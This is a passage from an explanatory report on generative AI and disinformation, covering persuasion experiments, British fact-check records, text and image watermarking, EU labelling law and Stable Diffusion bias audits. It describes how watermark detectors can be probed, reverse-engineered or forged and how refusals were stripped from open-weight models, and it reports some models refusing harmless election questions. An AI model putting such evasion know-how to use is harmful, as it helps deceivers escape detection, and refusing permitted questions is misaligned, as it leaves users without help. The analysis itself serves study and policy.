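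The persuasive system was therefore a small open model plus a large closed model that chose its replies, and OpenAI could in principle have shut off access to the closed model. An operator could probably use an open-weight model to choose the replies instead, but the experiments didn't test that. The operator would also need thousands of conversations with measured effects. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and replication materials, which lets other researchers check the results and might save an operator some of the work.

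### Refusals and repetition

Closed models might still be safer if they refused to help. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) sent 2,200 requests to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024 to see whether they would refuse. The requests covered each stage of an imaginary British operation, from news articles to fake accounts and replies that would make a story look popular. Half concerned false information about how to vote, and the rest claims about members of Parliament.

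Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the requests in either half. Llama 2 and Gemma have open weights, so whether a model was closed was a poor predictor of whether it would refuse. All three refused more often when the text was supposed to come from a right-wing person, and when it targeted women or Labour MPs rather than men or Conservatives. Some also refused harmless questions about the election.

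Refusal rates were low partly because many of the researchers' requests look innocent on their own, such as one for the profile of a left-wing resident of a particular town. A model that refused those would be useless for ordinary work. Williams and colleagues also asked 2,340 people to tell the models' text from human writing. For nine of the 13 models, people took the AI text for human more than half the time.

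An influence operation can use generative AI to repeat a claim in many human-sounding posts, each worded differently. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether this makes the claim more persuasive. They took posts that real campaigns had copied word for word, claiming that an American election was stolen and that a pandemic was planned, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. They then showed 1,200 people the copies, the paraphrases or unrelated posts.

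Neither version had a significant overall effect on belief. The paraphrases made people think the false story had wider support and the copies did not, but the difference between the two versions wasn't significant. Republicans' belief in the exact claims rose more than Democrats' after they read the paraphrases, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Most participants probably knew these stories already and had made up their minds, so the result may not hold for a new rumour. The copies made people less willing to share the posts, while the paraphrases had no significant effect on sharing, which was the clearest advantage of paraphrasing.

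### What British fact-checkers found

Fact-checkers' records show some of what actually circulates, whereas experiments measure how people respond to material that researchers choose. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analyses 112 fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Three of the four researchers work for Full Fact, and Peter Cunliffe-Jones created the method they used to assess harm, so the report is not an independent test of the charity's work or the method.

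They searched Full Fact's website for checks that mentioned AI, added some from internal records, and removed false matches by hand. They included any check that raised the possibility that AI had played a role. Full Fact was certain AI had played a role in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. The evidence was weaker in the rest, and some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software or by human impressionists.

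Full Fact prefers to check claims that are spreading widely, concern public debate or could hurt people, and it tends not to publish inconclusive checks. The 112 cases are therefore not a random sample of AI fakes, and they can show what kinds exist but not how common each kind is. Suspected AI content accounted for 24% of all Full Fact's checks in this period, up from 8% a year earlier. This is good evidence that AI fakes take up more of the fact-checkers' time, but it doesn't show that the public believes more falsehoods.

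Nearly all the material was video, audio or still images. Only two cases involved text from a chatbot, so the persuasion experiments and the British records cover almost entirely different material. Politics was the most common subject, and many videos imitated Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announcing invented fines or limits on personal freedom. Together the 112 items had tens of millions of views, and 22 had at least a million each.

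### Possible harm and proven harm

The harm assessment works as a series of questions. A false claim has to pass all of them before it counts as having a substantial potential for harm. The researchers found that 66 of the 112 failed at some point:

| Question | Cases that failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give a substantially false picture? | 17 | An AI image of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in American custody, when he really was in custody |
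| Would acting on it matter? | 19 | An expensive car that supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Did enough people believe it? | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, which had 1.8 million views but mostly sceptical replies |
| Could believers act on it, and would they want to? | 6 | A fake view of Hurricane Melissa, which mostly convinced people who lived outside its path |

The third question is the hardest to answer. Fact-checkers can read the replies to a post, but people who reply may differ from the much larger number who watch without replying.

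The other 46 cases passed. The possible harms included riots, abuse, fraud, damage to health, distrust of the police, and slow changes in political attitudes. Passing the test means that the conditions for harm were present and that similar claims had caused such harm before. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say it doesn't prove the harm happened. The method also depends on the quality of the earlier research. For slow changes in attitudes, the report relies repeatedly on a study of tabloid campaigns and Euroscepticism in England, which may be a poor guide to the effects of a viral video.

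A few cases come closer to actual harm. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, someone circulated an AI image in which a man resembling one of the injured, Arsen Ostrovsky, smiled while a woman applied fake blood. The replies included antisemitic abuse and threats against Ostrovsky. The researchers had no evidence that the abuse affected his health, which is what their method would count as harm.

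In another case, a fake article used the name of Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial expert, to promote a cryptocurrency platform. Some readers said they intended to use the platform. Nobody established that they lost money on it, though Lewis has described people who lost money to similar scams. British individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, but that total doesn't separate out the frauds that used AI.

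View counts were a poor guide to consequences. More than half of the cases with at least a million views had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of the MP George Freeman defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views but came up in Prime Minister's Questions.

### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

Participants in the experiments had a reason to pay attention, because they were paid and had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot. Most carried on well beyond that, for an average of nine minutes, which suggests they found it interesting. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy arguments about politics with an AI in their own time. People who come across a fake video of the prime minister while scrolling may watch it for only a few seconds.

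Experiments also leave out competing messages. In an election, voters hear from rival parties, friends and newspapers, often about the same issue on the same day. Participants in the British experiment heard one side and then gave their rating. They had a month to encounter other influences before the follow-up, and by then more than half of the effect had disappeared.

Research on ordinary campaigning suggests how much these differences matter. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 review of 40 field experiments, along with nine new ones, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Yet in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiment, untrained members of the public who argued for a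 policy by text message moved opinions by 4.7 points. Since amateurs had a much larger effect in an experiment than professional campaigns have in the field, the setting probably accounts for a good part of the chatbots' effect too. The comparison isn't exact, because opinions about a policy are easier to change than votes.

The 2026 experiment did find an effect on behaviour. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. These donations make it harder to dismiss the opinion shifts as people telling researchers what they want to hear, but the participants had still agreed to have the conversation.

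### A hypothetical campaign

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. Suppose a covert campaign wants to change opinion on one policy in a country of 40 million voters. It draws 1% of them, or 400,000 people, into a full conversation with its chatbot. They respond like the participants in the British experiment, and 40% of the effect lasts a month. The effect size and the share that lasts come from that experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

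Average shift among all voters = share reached × effect on those reached

Immediately: 0.01 × 9.4 = 0.094 points

After a month: 0.094 × 0.4 = 0.038 points

An ordinary opinion poll couldn't detect either shift on a scale of 0 to 100. Even 1% is probably a high estimate for a covert operation, because 400,000 people would each have to talk to it for nine minutes, or 60,000 hours in total. The real effect could also be smaller if most of the people who agreed to talk already held the campaign's view.

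If 20% of voters discussed the policy with a popular chatbot that argued for one side, the average shift would be about 1.9 points at first and 0.75 after a month, which could matter in a close referendum. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, so the companies that run them have the reach that covert operators lack.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Despite the lower cost, the paper concludes that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat to democracy because it is hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

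### Are the fears overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the best-known case that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They responded in turn to the worries that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

On quantity, the essay argues that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already cheap and easy to find, yet most people saw few of them. A small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people consumed most of them, and AI does not enlarge that group or give people more time. On quality, the essay notes that people had been able to make convincing fakes with Photoshop for decades and that AI can also improve reliable journalism. Reliable news is so much more common that, for misinformation to outweigh it, AI would have to raise the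 appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable content. On personalisation, the essay argues that reaching people still costs money and that targeted political messages have small effects.

The argument that personalisation adds little has held up well, since personalisation added only 0.4 points in the later British experiments. The argument about quantity is still plausible. AI cases make up a growing share of Full Fact's records, which shows that supply has grown but can't show whether demand has.

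The argument about quality looks weaker now, because it was mostly about articles and pictures. In a footnote, the essay set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people and then feeding them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". Anthropic has since caught operators using AI to impersonate people in private conversations, and a swarm of AI agents could do the same on a larger scale. AI has also proved most persuasive in conversation. Simon, Altay and Mercier also limited their claims by noting that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with strong news media.

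Part of the disagreement is about which harms to count. An experiment that compares group averages could find an effect near zero and miss rare cases with terrible consequences. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite two such cases, neither of which involved AI. Hundreds of thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story about a child abuse ring in a Washington restaurant, and one of them attacked the place. The story's huge audience made it more likely to reach someone who would act on it violently. Very few South Africans had heard of the theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, but it did its damage by reaching President Thabo Mbeki, whose health policy had disastrous results.

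The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for elections than for fraud, abuse or violence. They don't really deny this, since their 2023 essay names scams and non-consensual pornography as problems that alarm about misinformation could overshadow.

### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. It can work as long as the public knows that fakes are possible, even if nobody has made one.

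Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that there is limited evidence that the tactic can work for politicians, but they don't think it depends on AI. They note that in 2017, years before generative AI was in wide use, Donald Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape was authentic. They think such a denial works mainly when people already trust the person making it.

That is probably true of loyal supporters. For everyone else, it may matter whether an expert can settle the question, which has become difficult with sound recordings. Full Fact found that experts often couldn't tell whether a voice came from an AI or a skilled impersonator. If they can't prove that a false recording is false, they may also struggle to prove that a real one is real. The fake Bondi Beach image went further and suggested that a real victim was an actor.

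Neither kind of evidence can show how often true recordings are dismissed as fake. The persuasion experiments tested whether people accept claims, and the Full Fact collection contains only false or misleading items, so it would leave out a true recording that someone had dismissed. But there are signs that people are vulnerable to such denials. Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at telling true news from false but tended to be too sceptical of true news. Loud warnings about AI fakes could make that worse. Some labelling schemes try to provide a reliable record of where a picture or recording came from, which would give an honest witness better evidence.

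## Watermarks and labels for AI-made content

Developers can mark AI-made content in two main ways. They can attach a signed record of where a file came from, or build a faint statistical pattern, called a watermark, into the content itself. Both methods work only if whoever runs the model cooperates, so marking is hardest to ensure for models that anyone can download.

### Signed records of origin

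The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or image generator that supports the standard attaches a short statement to each picture, saying, for instance, which program made it. It also computes a digital fingerprint of the file, then signs the statement and the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has changed the picture since, its fingerprint will differ from the signed one. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, so the record becomes a history of the file.

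A valid record proves that the key holder signed this statement about this exact file. It doesn't prove that the picture isn't misleading, because a photograph of a staged scene gets the same signature as any other. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls this a "validity gap". The paper adds that the place and author details in a record could endanger activists and whistleblowers.

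A missing C2PA record proves very little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its record. C2PA therefore mainly helps people who want others to believe them. A photographer at Bondi Beach with a signing camera could have backed up a genuine picture of the injured. Whoever made the fake picture had no reason to attach a record, and few people would have noticed that it lacked one.

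Google has built the standard into the cameras of its Pixel phones. Version 2.3 of the standard, from December 2025, added support for live video and plain text. Text is harder to protect this way because people retype it or copy only part of it, so developers also use watermarks.

### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to watermark a language model's text without retraining the model. At each step, the model scores every word (strictly, every token) in its vocabulary, and software picks the next one according to those scores. To add the watermark, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It raises the scores of the green words slightly and then picks as usual. The lists change at every step, so the text doesn't keep favouring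 the same words.

If the model is almost certain of the next word, the small increase makes no difference, so after "Barack" it will write "Obama" even when "Obama" is on the red list. A simpler version in the same paper banned red words, which would sometimes have prevented the model from writing that name.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green words and compares the count with what chance would produce:

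z = (s − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

Here T is the number of words, g is the green share of the vocabulary and s is the number of green words in the text. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the standard deviation for text written without the key. In a 200-word article with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, chance would produce about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the article has 80, z = 30 / 6.1 = 4.9.

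Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. That error rate is low for a single article, but a platform that checked ten million human-written texts a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

The result depends heavily on length and on later editing. In these invented cases the model always chooses green words 40% of the time:

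| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 20 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| 200 words | 80 | 50 | 4.9 |
| 200 words, half of them replaced by a person | 65 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 800 words | 320 | 200 | 9.8 |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, which a small open-weight model wrote as continuations of news-like text. With half the vocabulary on the green list, the detector caught 98.4% of them. The passages it missed were mostly predictable ones, typically where the model had reproduced human writing from its training data. Computer code poses the same problem because the model often has little choice about what to write next. Very repetitive human writing can be mistaken for watermarked text because the same pair of words gets the same colour every time. The paper therefore recommends counting each repeated phrase only once.

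### SynthID-Text and its live test

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model alone. Other methods leave the probabilities unchanged on average and replace only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who knows about pi could later work out where the moves came from.

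SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks text by choosing each word through a tournament. The software draws several candidate words according to the model's probabilities. A secret key and the few words before the candidates determine a random-looking score for each one. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and repeats this until one is left, which becomes the next word. A detector with the key can recalculate the scores of the words in a text and check whether they are higher than chance would predict.

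Google tested the method on real users by using a watermarked model to answer some of the requests to its Gemini chatbot. According to Anthropic's account of the paper, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from the unmarked model, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't bother readers, but these results don't show how often a detector would still find the mark after people had edited the text.

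Google also released the method as open source, which it could do without giving away its own watermark because only the key has to stay secret. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor, now uses a version of it for Claude. The release also let outside researchers study the method on their own models.

A detected watermark shows that the model probably helped produce the text. Anthropic says its watermark carries no information about the user and can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark even though the ideas are someone else's, while light proofreading may change too few words for the mark to be detected. The Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines had ChatGPT polish their articles, and a watermark on those would have looked the same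 as one on the work of an honest journalist writing in a second language. OpenAI caught the operators through their accounts and prompts, which a watermark doesn't reveal.

Short texts are another gap. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice, told critics of the EU's rules that watermarks worsen writing only in very short texts (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The drafters discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Most social media comments are shorter than that. Pooling the posts of one suspicious account could help an investigator, but only if the developer watermarks short texts. Ten 50-word posts with 40% green words would together give a z of 7.7.

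### The dilemma over detectors

C2PA uses one key to sign and another to check, so publishing the second doesn't help a forger. The text watermarks described above use the same secret to add the mark and to detect it. If a developer published that secret, anyone could check any text, but a propagandist could also see which words revealed the watermark. A forger could also add the mark to text the model never wrote. For example, a politician's allies could circulate a marked copy of a genuine leaked memo to make it look like an AI fake.

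A developer can instead keep the key secret and offer the detector as an online service. This is safer, but someone trying to evade detection can still test one draft after another until the service finds no watermark. Limiting who can use the service makes that harder but also shuts out ordinary readers. Keeping the key secret doesn't fully protect the watermark either. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) notes that attackers can reverse-engineer some watermarks and then remove or forge them.

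Anthropic has restricted access to its text detector. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other groups can apply to use it, and the company says it plans to widen access. Anyone can use its checker for signed files for free. Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that the law promises people clear information, but most people can't use the detectors. This complaint is fair for text. Still, a few hundred fact-checkers with access could check widely shared articles on everyone's behalf, and they would be less likely than the general public to help someone evade the detector.

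Restricted access also makes it hard to verify that a model is watermarked at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude for a watermark without the key. He asked the model to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words, such as fruits. Because SynthID-Text takes the preceding words into account, a watermark should make the choice vary consistently with the number. In ten versions of the test, Desyatirikov found no sign of a watermark in a Claude model that Anthropic says has one.

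Desyatirikov then ran the same test on an open-weight model with a known watermark and found a possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word when the words just before it have already appeared in the output. A small change to the code makes it count the user's prompt as well. With that change, the test found nothing even though the watermark was still working, because the test relied on copying from the prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's version includes this change.

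In a redesigned test, the model assembled the number itself. The probability of the favoured word now varied by about 57 percentage points on the marked Claude model, compared with 7 and 12 points on two related models that were presumably unmarked. But the marked model refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the numbers, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open-weight model with no watermark also varied by 59 points on a similar test. After Anthropic added watermarks to the two related models, one of them developed a shift of the same size without refusing any requests. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took far more work than a regulator could do for every model. Supervised access to the key would settle the question much faster.

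### Why open weights are the hard case

Both text watermarks are added by separate code that picks the next word after the weights have produced their probabilities. That code runs on the developer's servers if the model is closed, but a downloaded model's user runs it on their own computer and can leave out the marking step. They can also leave out signed records, which the software attaches after the model has finished a picture.

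A developer could instead train the mark into the weights, so that the model tends to produce the pattern even when the user runs it with ordinary software. Desyatirikov cites work from 2024 in which models learned a watermark through distillation, that is, by training on another model's output.

A watermark trained into a model's weights is hard to make last. It is a learned behavior, much like a refusal, and further training can weaken it, even by accident, as when a company adapts the model to its own documents. The developer also can't repair the watermark after release. If someone learns to forge a closed model's watermark, the developer can change the key for all future text, but existing copies of an open-weight model will keep producing the old pattern.

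A fragile mark could still catch the many careless operators. DC Weekly's operators accidentally published their instructions to the model, so they might well have left a watermark in place. But one skilled person can remove a mark and post the altered model for everyone else. People have already done this with the refusals in the Llama models that CopyCop apparently runs.

The first draft of the EU code suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. A summary of the final code by the law firm PLMJ mentions only a recommendation to build watermarking into the model.

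### What EU law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the work between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. Its main duties are now all in force:

| Duty | Who has it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way | Providers | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
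| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |
| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |

The four-month delay for older systems came from an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay applied only to the marking duty. By early December, Anthropic listed nearly twenty Claude models as watermarked, though it warned that the text watermark may be unreliable on some older models under certain settings.

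The exceptions matter for disinformation. Publishers don't have to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A European outlet could therefore accept an article like those from Bogus Bylines, edit it and publish it under its own name without disclosing the use of AI. The definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a fake video of a prime minister as a hobby has no duty to label it.

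The European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code for complying with the Act. Signatories can rely on its measures, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers need several layers of marking because the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that the code calls for both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Signatories also promise not to deliberately strip existing metadata marks and to offer the public free detection. By February 2, 2027, they have to make their detectors work together so that fact-checkers don't have to try each one separately.

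The marking duty applies to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not to the models inside them. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's open-weight model has to mark its output. A developer that only posts weights doesn't, although it can sign the code. The Act exempts some open-source systems from other rules, but not from Article 50. This puts the duty on whoever controls the marking step, which makes sense as long as they obey the law, but a propaganda network with its own servers in Russia has no reason to do so.

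By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. They include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have all released open-weight models. The list doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Those three still have to obey Article 50 if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they haven't promised to do so in the way the code sets out.

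### Do labels change what people believe?

A machine-readable mark has no effect on readers until someone turns it into a visible label. According to Uuk's summary, the Cambridge researcher Walter Pasquarelli told POLITICO that AI providers will have to work with platforms on this. He also points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. If so, labels could slow the spread of a fake even among people who still believe it.

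Labels also affect how people judge the author. Loth and colleagues describe 2026 research by Nakano and colleagues on a "transparency penalty". Disclosing that AI wrote a text generally made its source seem less trustworthy, competent and warm, though the effect was weaker among people who knew more about AI. This is a problem for labelling policy because plenty of AI-written text is accurate. A health charity that labels a correct leaflet may lose trust that a propagandist would keep by hiding the use of AI.

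When some people label their AI-made content, unlabelled fakes may become more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. In research on fact-check warnings, when some false headlines carried a warning, people found false headlines without one somewhat more believable. The effect may be different for AI labels, which describe how someone made a picture, not whether it is accurate. But a reader used to seeing labels on AI pictures could easily assume that an unlabelled picture is a real photograph.

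A hypothetical example shows why the assumption that unlabelled pictures are not AI-made is partly right but still dangerous. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and 20 of those are meant to deceive. Honest users label 240 of the AI pictures, and the deceivers label none. Only 60 of the 760 unlabelled pictures are AI-made, or about 8%, compared with 30% of the whole feed. But all 20 deceptive pictures are unlabelled, so they are slightly more common in that group (2.6%) than in the whole feed (2%), and readers who trust unlabelled pictures will be less alert to them.

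Telling people to be suspicious of everything isn't a good substitute for watermarks and labels. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, cite research in which suspicion didn't make people better at spotting fakes. The 21 specialists they surveyed also had little confidence in technical detection tools, rating their effectiveness at about 3.4 out of 7, and preferred standards for recording where content comes from. The sample was small and mostly European, but the preference is reasonable, because helping an honest source prove where a picture came from is easier than getting a dishonest one to disclose it.

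## Stereotypes in Stable Diffusion and the audits of its training data

Labelling a picture of a male judge as AI-made doesn't show that the generator draws nearly all judges as men. Researchers made some of the earliest detailed measurements of this kind of bias on Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022 with downloadable weights. Its developers trained it on LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Outsiders could therefore compare the model's pictures with its training pictures, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's DALL·E 2, a closed rival.

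### What the first audits found

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations, with a prompt that mentioned neither race nor gender. They classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, whereas 56% of software developers in the United States were white. They classified all the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women.

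These percentages depend on how Bianchi and colleagues classified the faces. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns text and pictures into lists of numbers and is also part of Stable Diffusion. They averaged CLIP's numbers for photographs of people who had described themselves as white, Black or Asian, and assigned each generated face to the group with the closest average. A face that most people would see as Latino was therefore counted as white, Black or Asian. They also wanted to draw attention to striking cases and chose some occupations for their known imbalances, so their results don't show how the model behaves on average.

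In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues compared pictures of workers in 146 occupations, generated by DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. To avoid deciding the gender or ethnicity of imaginary people, they also generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender, an ethnicity or both, and used software to sort these into 24 groups by visual similarity. They then checked which group each picture of a worker most resembled. The table shows the percentage of worker pictures whose closest group had "woman" as one of the two most common gender terms in its prompts.

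| Occupations, by share of women in the US workforce | Women among real workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

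Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the lowest and highest fifths of occupations, but drew far too few women in the fifths between. This included the fourth fifth, where most real workers are women and exaggerating the stereotype would have meant drawing too many. The main pattern is therefore a general tendency to draw men, although some occupations went the other way, such as nurses, who were all women in Bianchi and colleagues' pictures. DALL·E 2 was the most skewed in every row. It was also skewed on ethnicity. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of real workers are Black, but only 4.5% of its pictures resembled the groups linked to Black people, compared with 16.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

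Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 popular models that other people had adapted from Stable Diffusion. The diversity of the models' pictures varied with how they had been adapted. Further training could therefore change the bias as well as pass it on, so Seger and colleagues' warning that flaws spread from a base model to the models built from it is only partly right here.

Journalists did the third audit, Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). They generated 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime, or 5,100 in all. Reporters classified each person's gender by eye, because automatic tools often mistake women of colour for men. About 3% of the judges in the pictures were women, compared with 34% of real American judges. The journalists also calculated the average colour of each face and matched it to one of six skin types. About 70%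 of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although 70% of real fast-food workers in the United States are white. Bloomberg points out that skin tone isn't the same as race. The average colour of a face also depends on the lighting, so a model that drew dim fast-food kitchens would seem to draw workers with darker skin.

By then, users of one design platform, Canva, had generated 114 million images with Stable Diffusion. That count does not measure how such images affect the people who see them.

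### Did the model exaggerate its training data?

All three audits compared the pictures with the American workforce, so they couldn't show how much of the gap was bias amplification, the skew of the output minus the skew of the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for 62 occupations:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

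Here G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures of an occupation, and T is the percentage in the training pictures. The vertical bars give each percentage's distance from an even split, in either direction. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations in which the majority changed from one gender to the other.

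For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". To find training pictures, they searched LAION's captions for the name of the occupation. In this first comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 points. That was puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching its data.

Much of the explanation is that people tend to mention someone's gender in a caption when it is unexpected. In LAION, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, and those disproportionately accompany pictures of men. Some words also meant different things in the captions and the prompts. Captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company or club,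 while the model mostly drew national leaders.

Suppose that women make up 30% of the plumbers in all the training pictures, 15% of those whose captions resemble the prompt, and 12% of those the model draws. (These numbers are invented.)

Compared with all captions: |12 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 38 − 20 = 18 points

Compared with matching captions: |12 − 50| − |15 − 50| = 38 − 35 = 3 points

The model and its pictures are the same in both lines. Only the choice of training pictures has changed, and the amplification has fallen from 18 points to 3. The real results moved in the same direction:

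| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt that don't state a gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The figure in the last row is low partly because many captions specified a gender, and the model generated that gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't specify one, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. In the fourth row, the remaining amplification averaged 1.11 points with "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points with "A portrait photo of".

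One could object that comparing the model's output only with training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt understates its bias. The training data included many female mechanics, yet the model produces them mainly when the prompt specifies a woman. Whether that counts as amplification depends on whether "the data" means all the pictures of mechanics or only the ones with plain captions. The distinction makes no difference to someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men in ten pictures, but it matters to a developer trying to fix the skew. If the skew comes from the captions, adding pictures of female mechanics may achieve little as long as their captions all say "female mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

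This analysis required public training data and a tool for searching it. But Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to interpret prompts, and OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so the researchers couldn't work out how much of the remaining skew came from that data.

### Hateful captions in a growing dataset

Public captions also let researchers look for content worse than an imbalance. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) found pornography, depictions of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million captioned pictures. LAION then built a much larger collection. Many researchers believed that quantity would make up for bad material, and *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the larger collection was any cleaner.

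They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, which has about 2.3 billion pairs. They scored each caption with hate-speech detection software and counted those it rated more than 50% likely to be hateful, targeted or aggressive. The share rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. The paper reports an increase of about 12%, a cautious figure that allows for the margins of error, but the central estimates give 15%. The number of such captions grew far more, from roughly 1.2 million to roughly 8 million, because the dataset had grown.

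The higher rate may not be due to size. LAION had also relaxed its filter for how closely a caption must match its picture, and the larger collection may have drawn on worse parts of the web. With only two datasets, the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. The software also gave a high hate score to a headline attacking President Biden's spending on illegal immigrants, which many people would call hostile politics rather than hate speech. Such errors affect the totals more than the comparison, since the same software scored both datasets.

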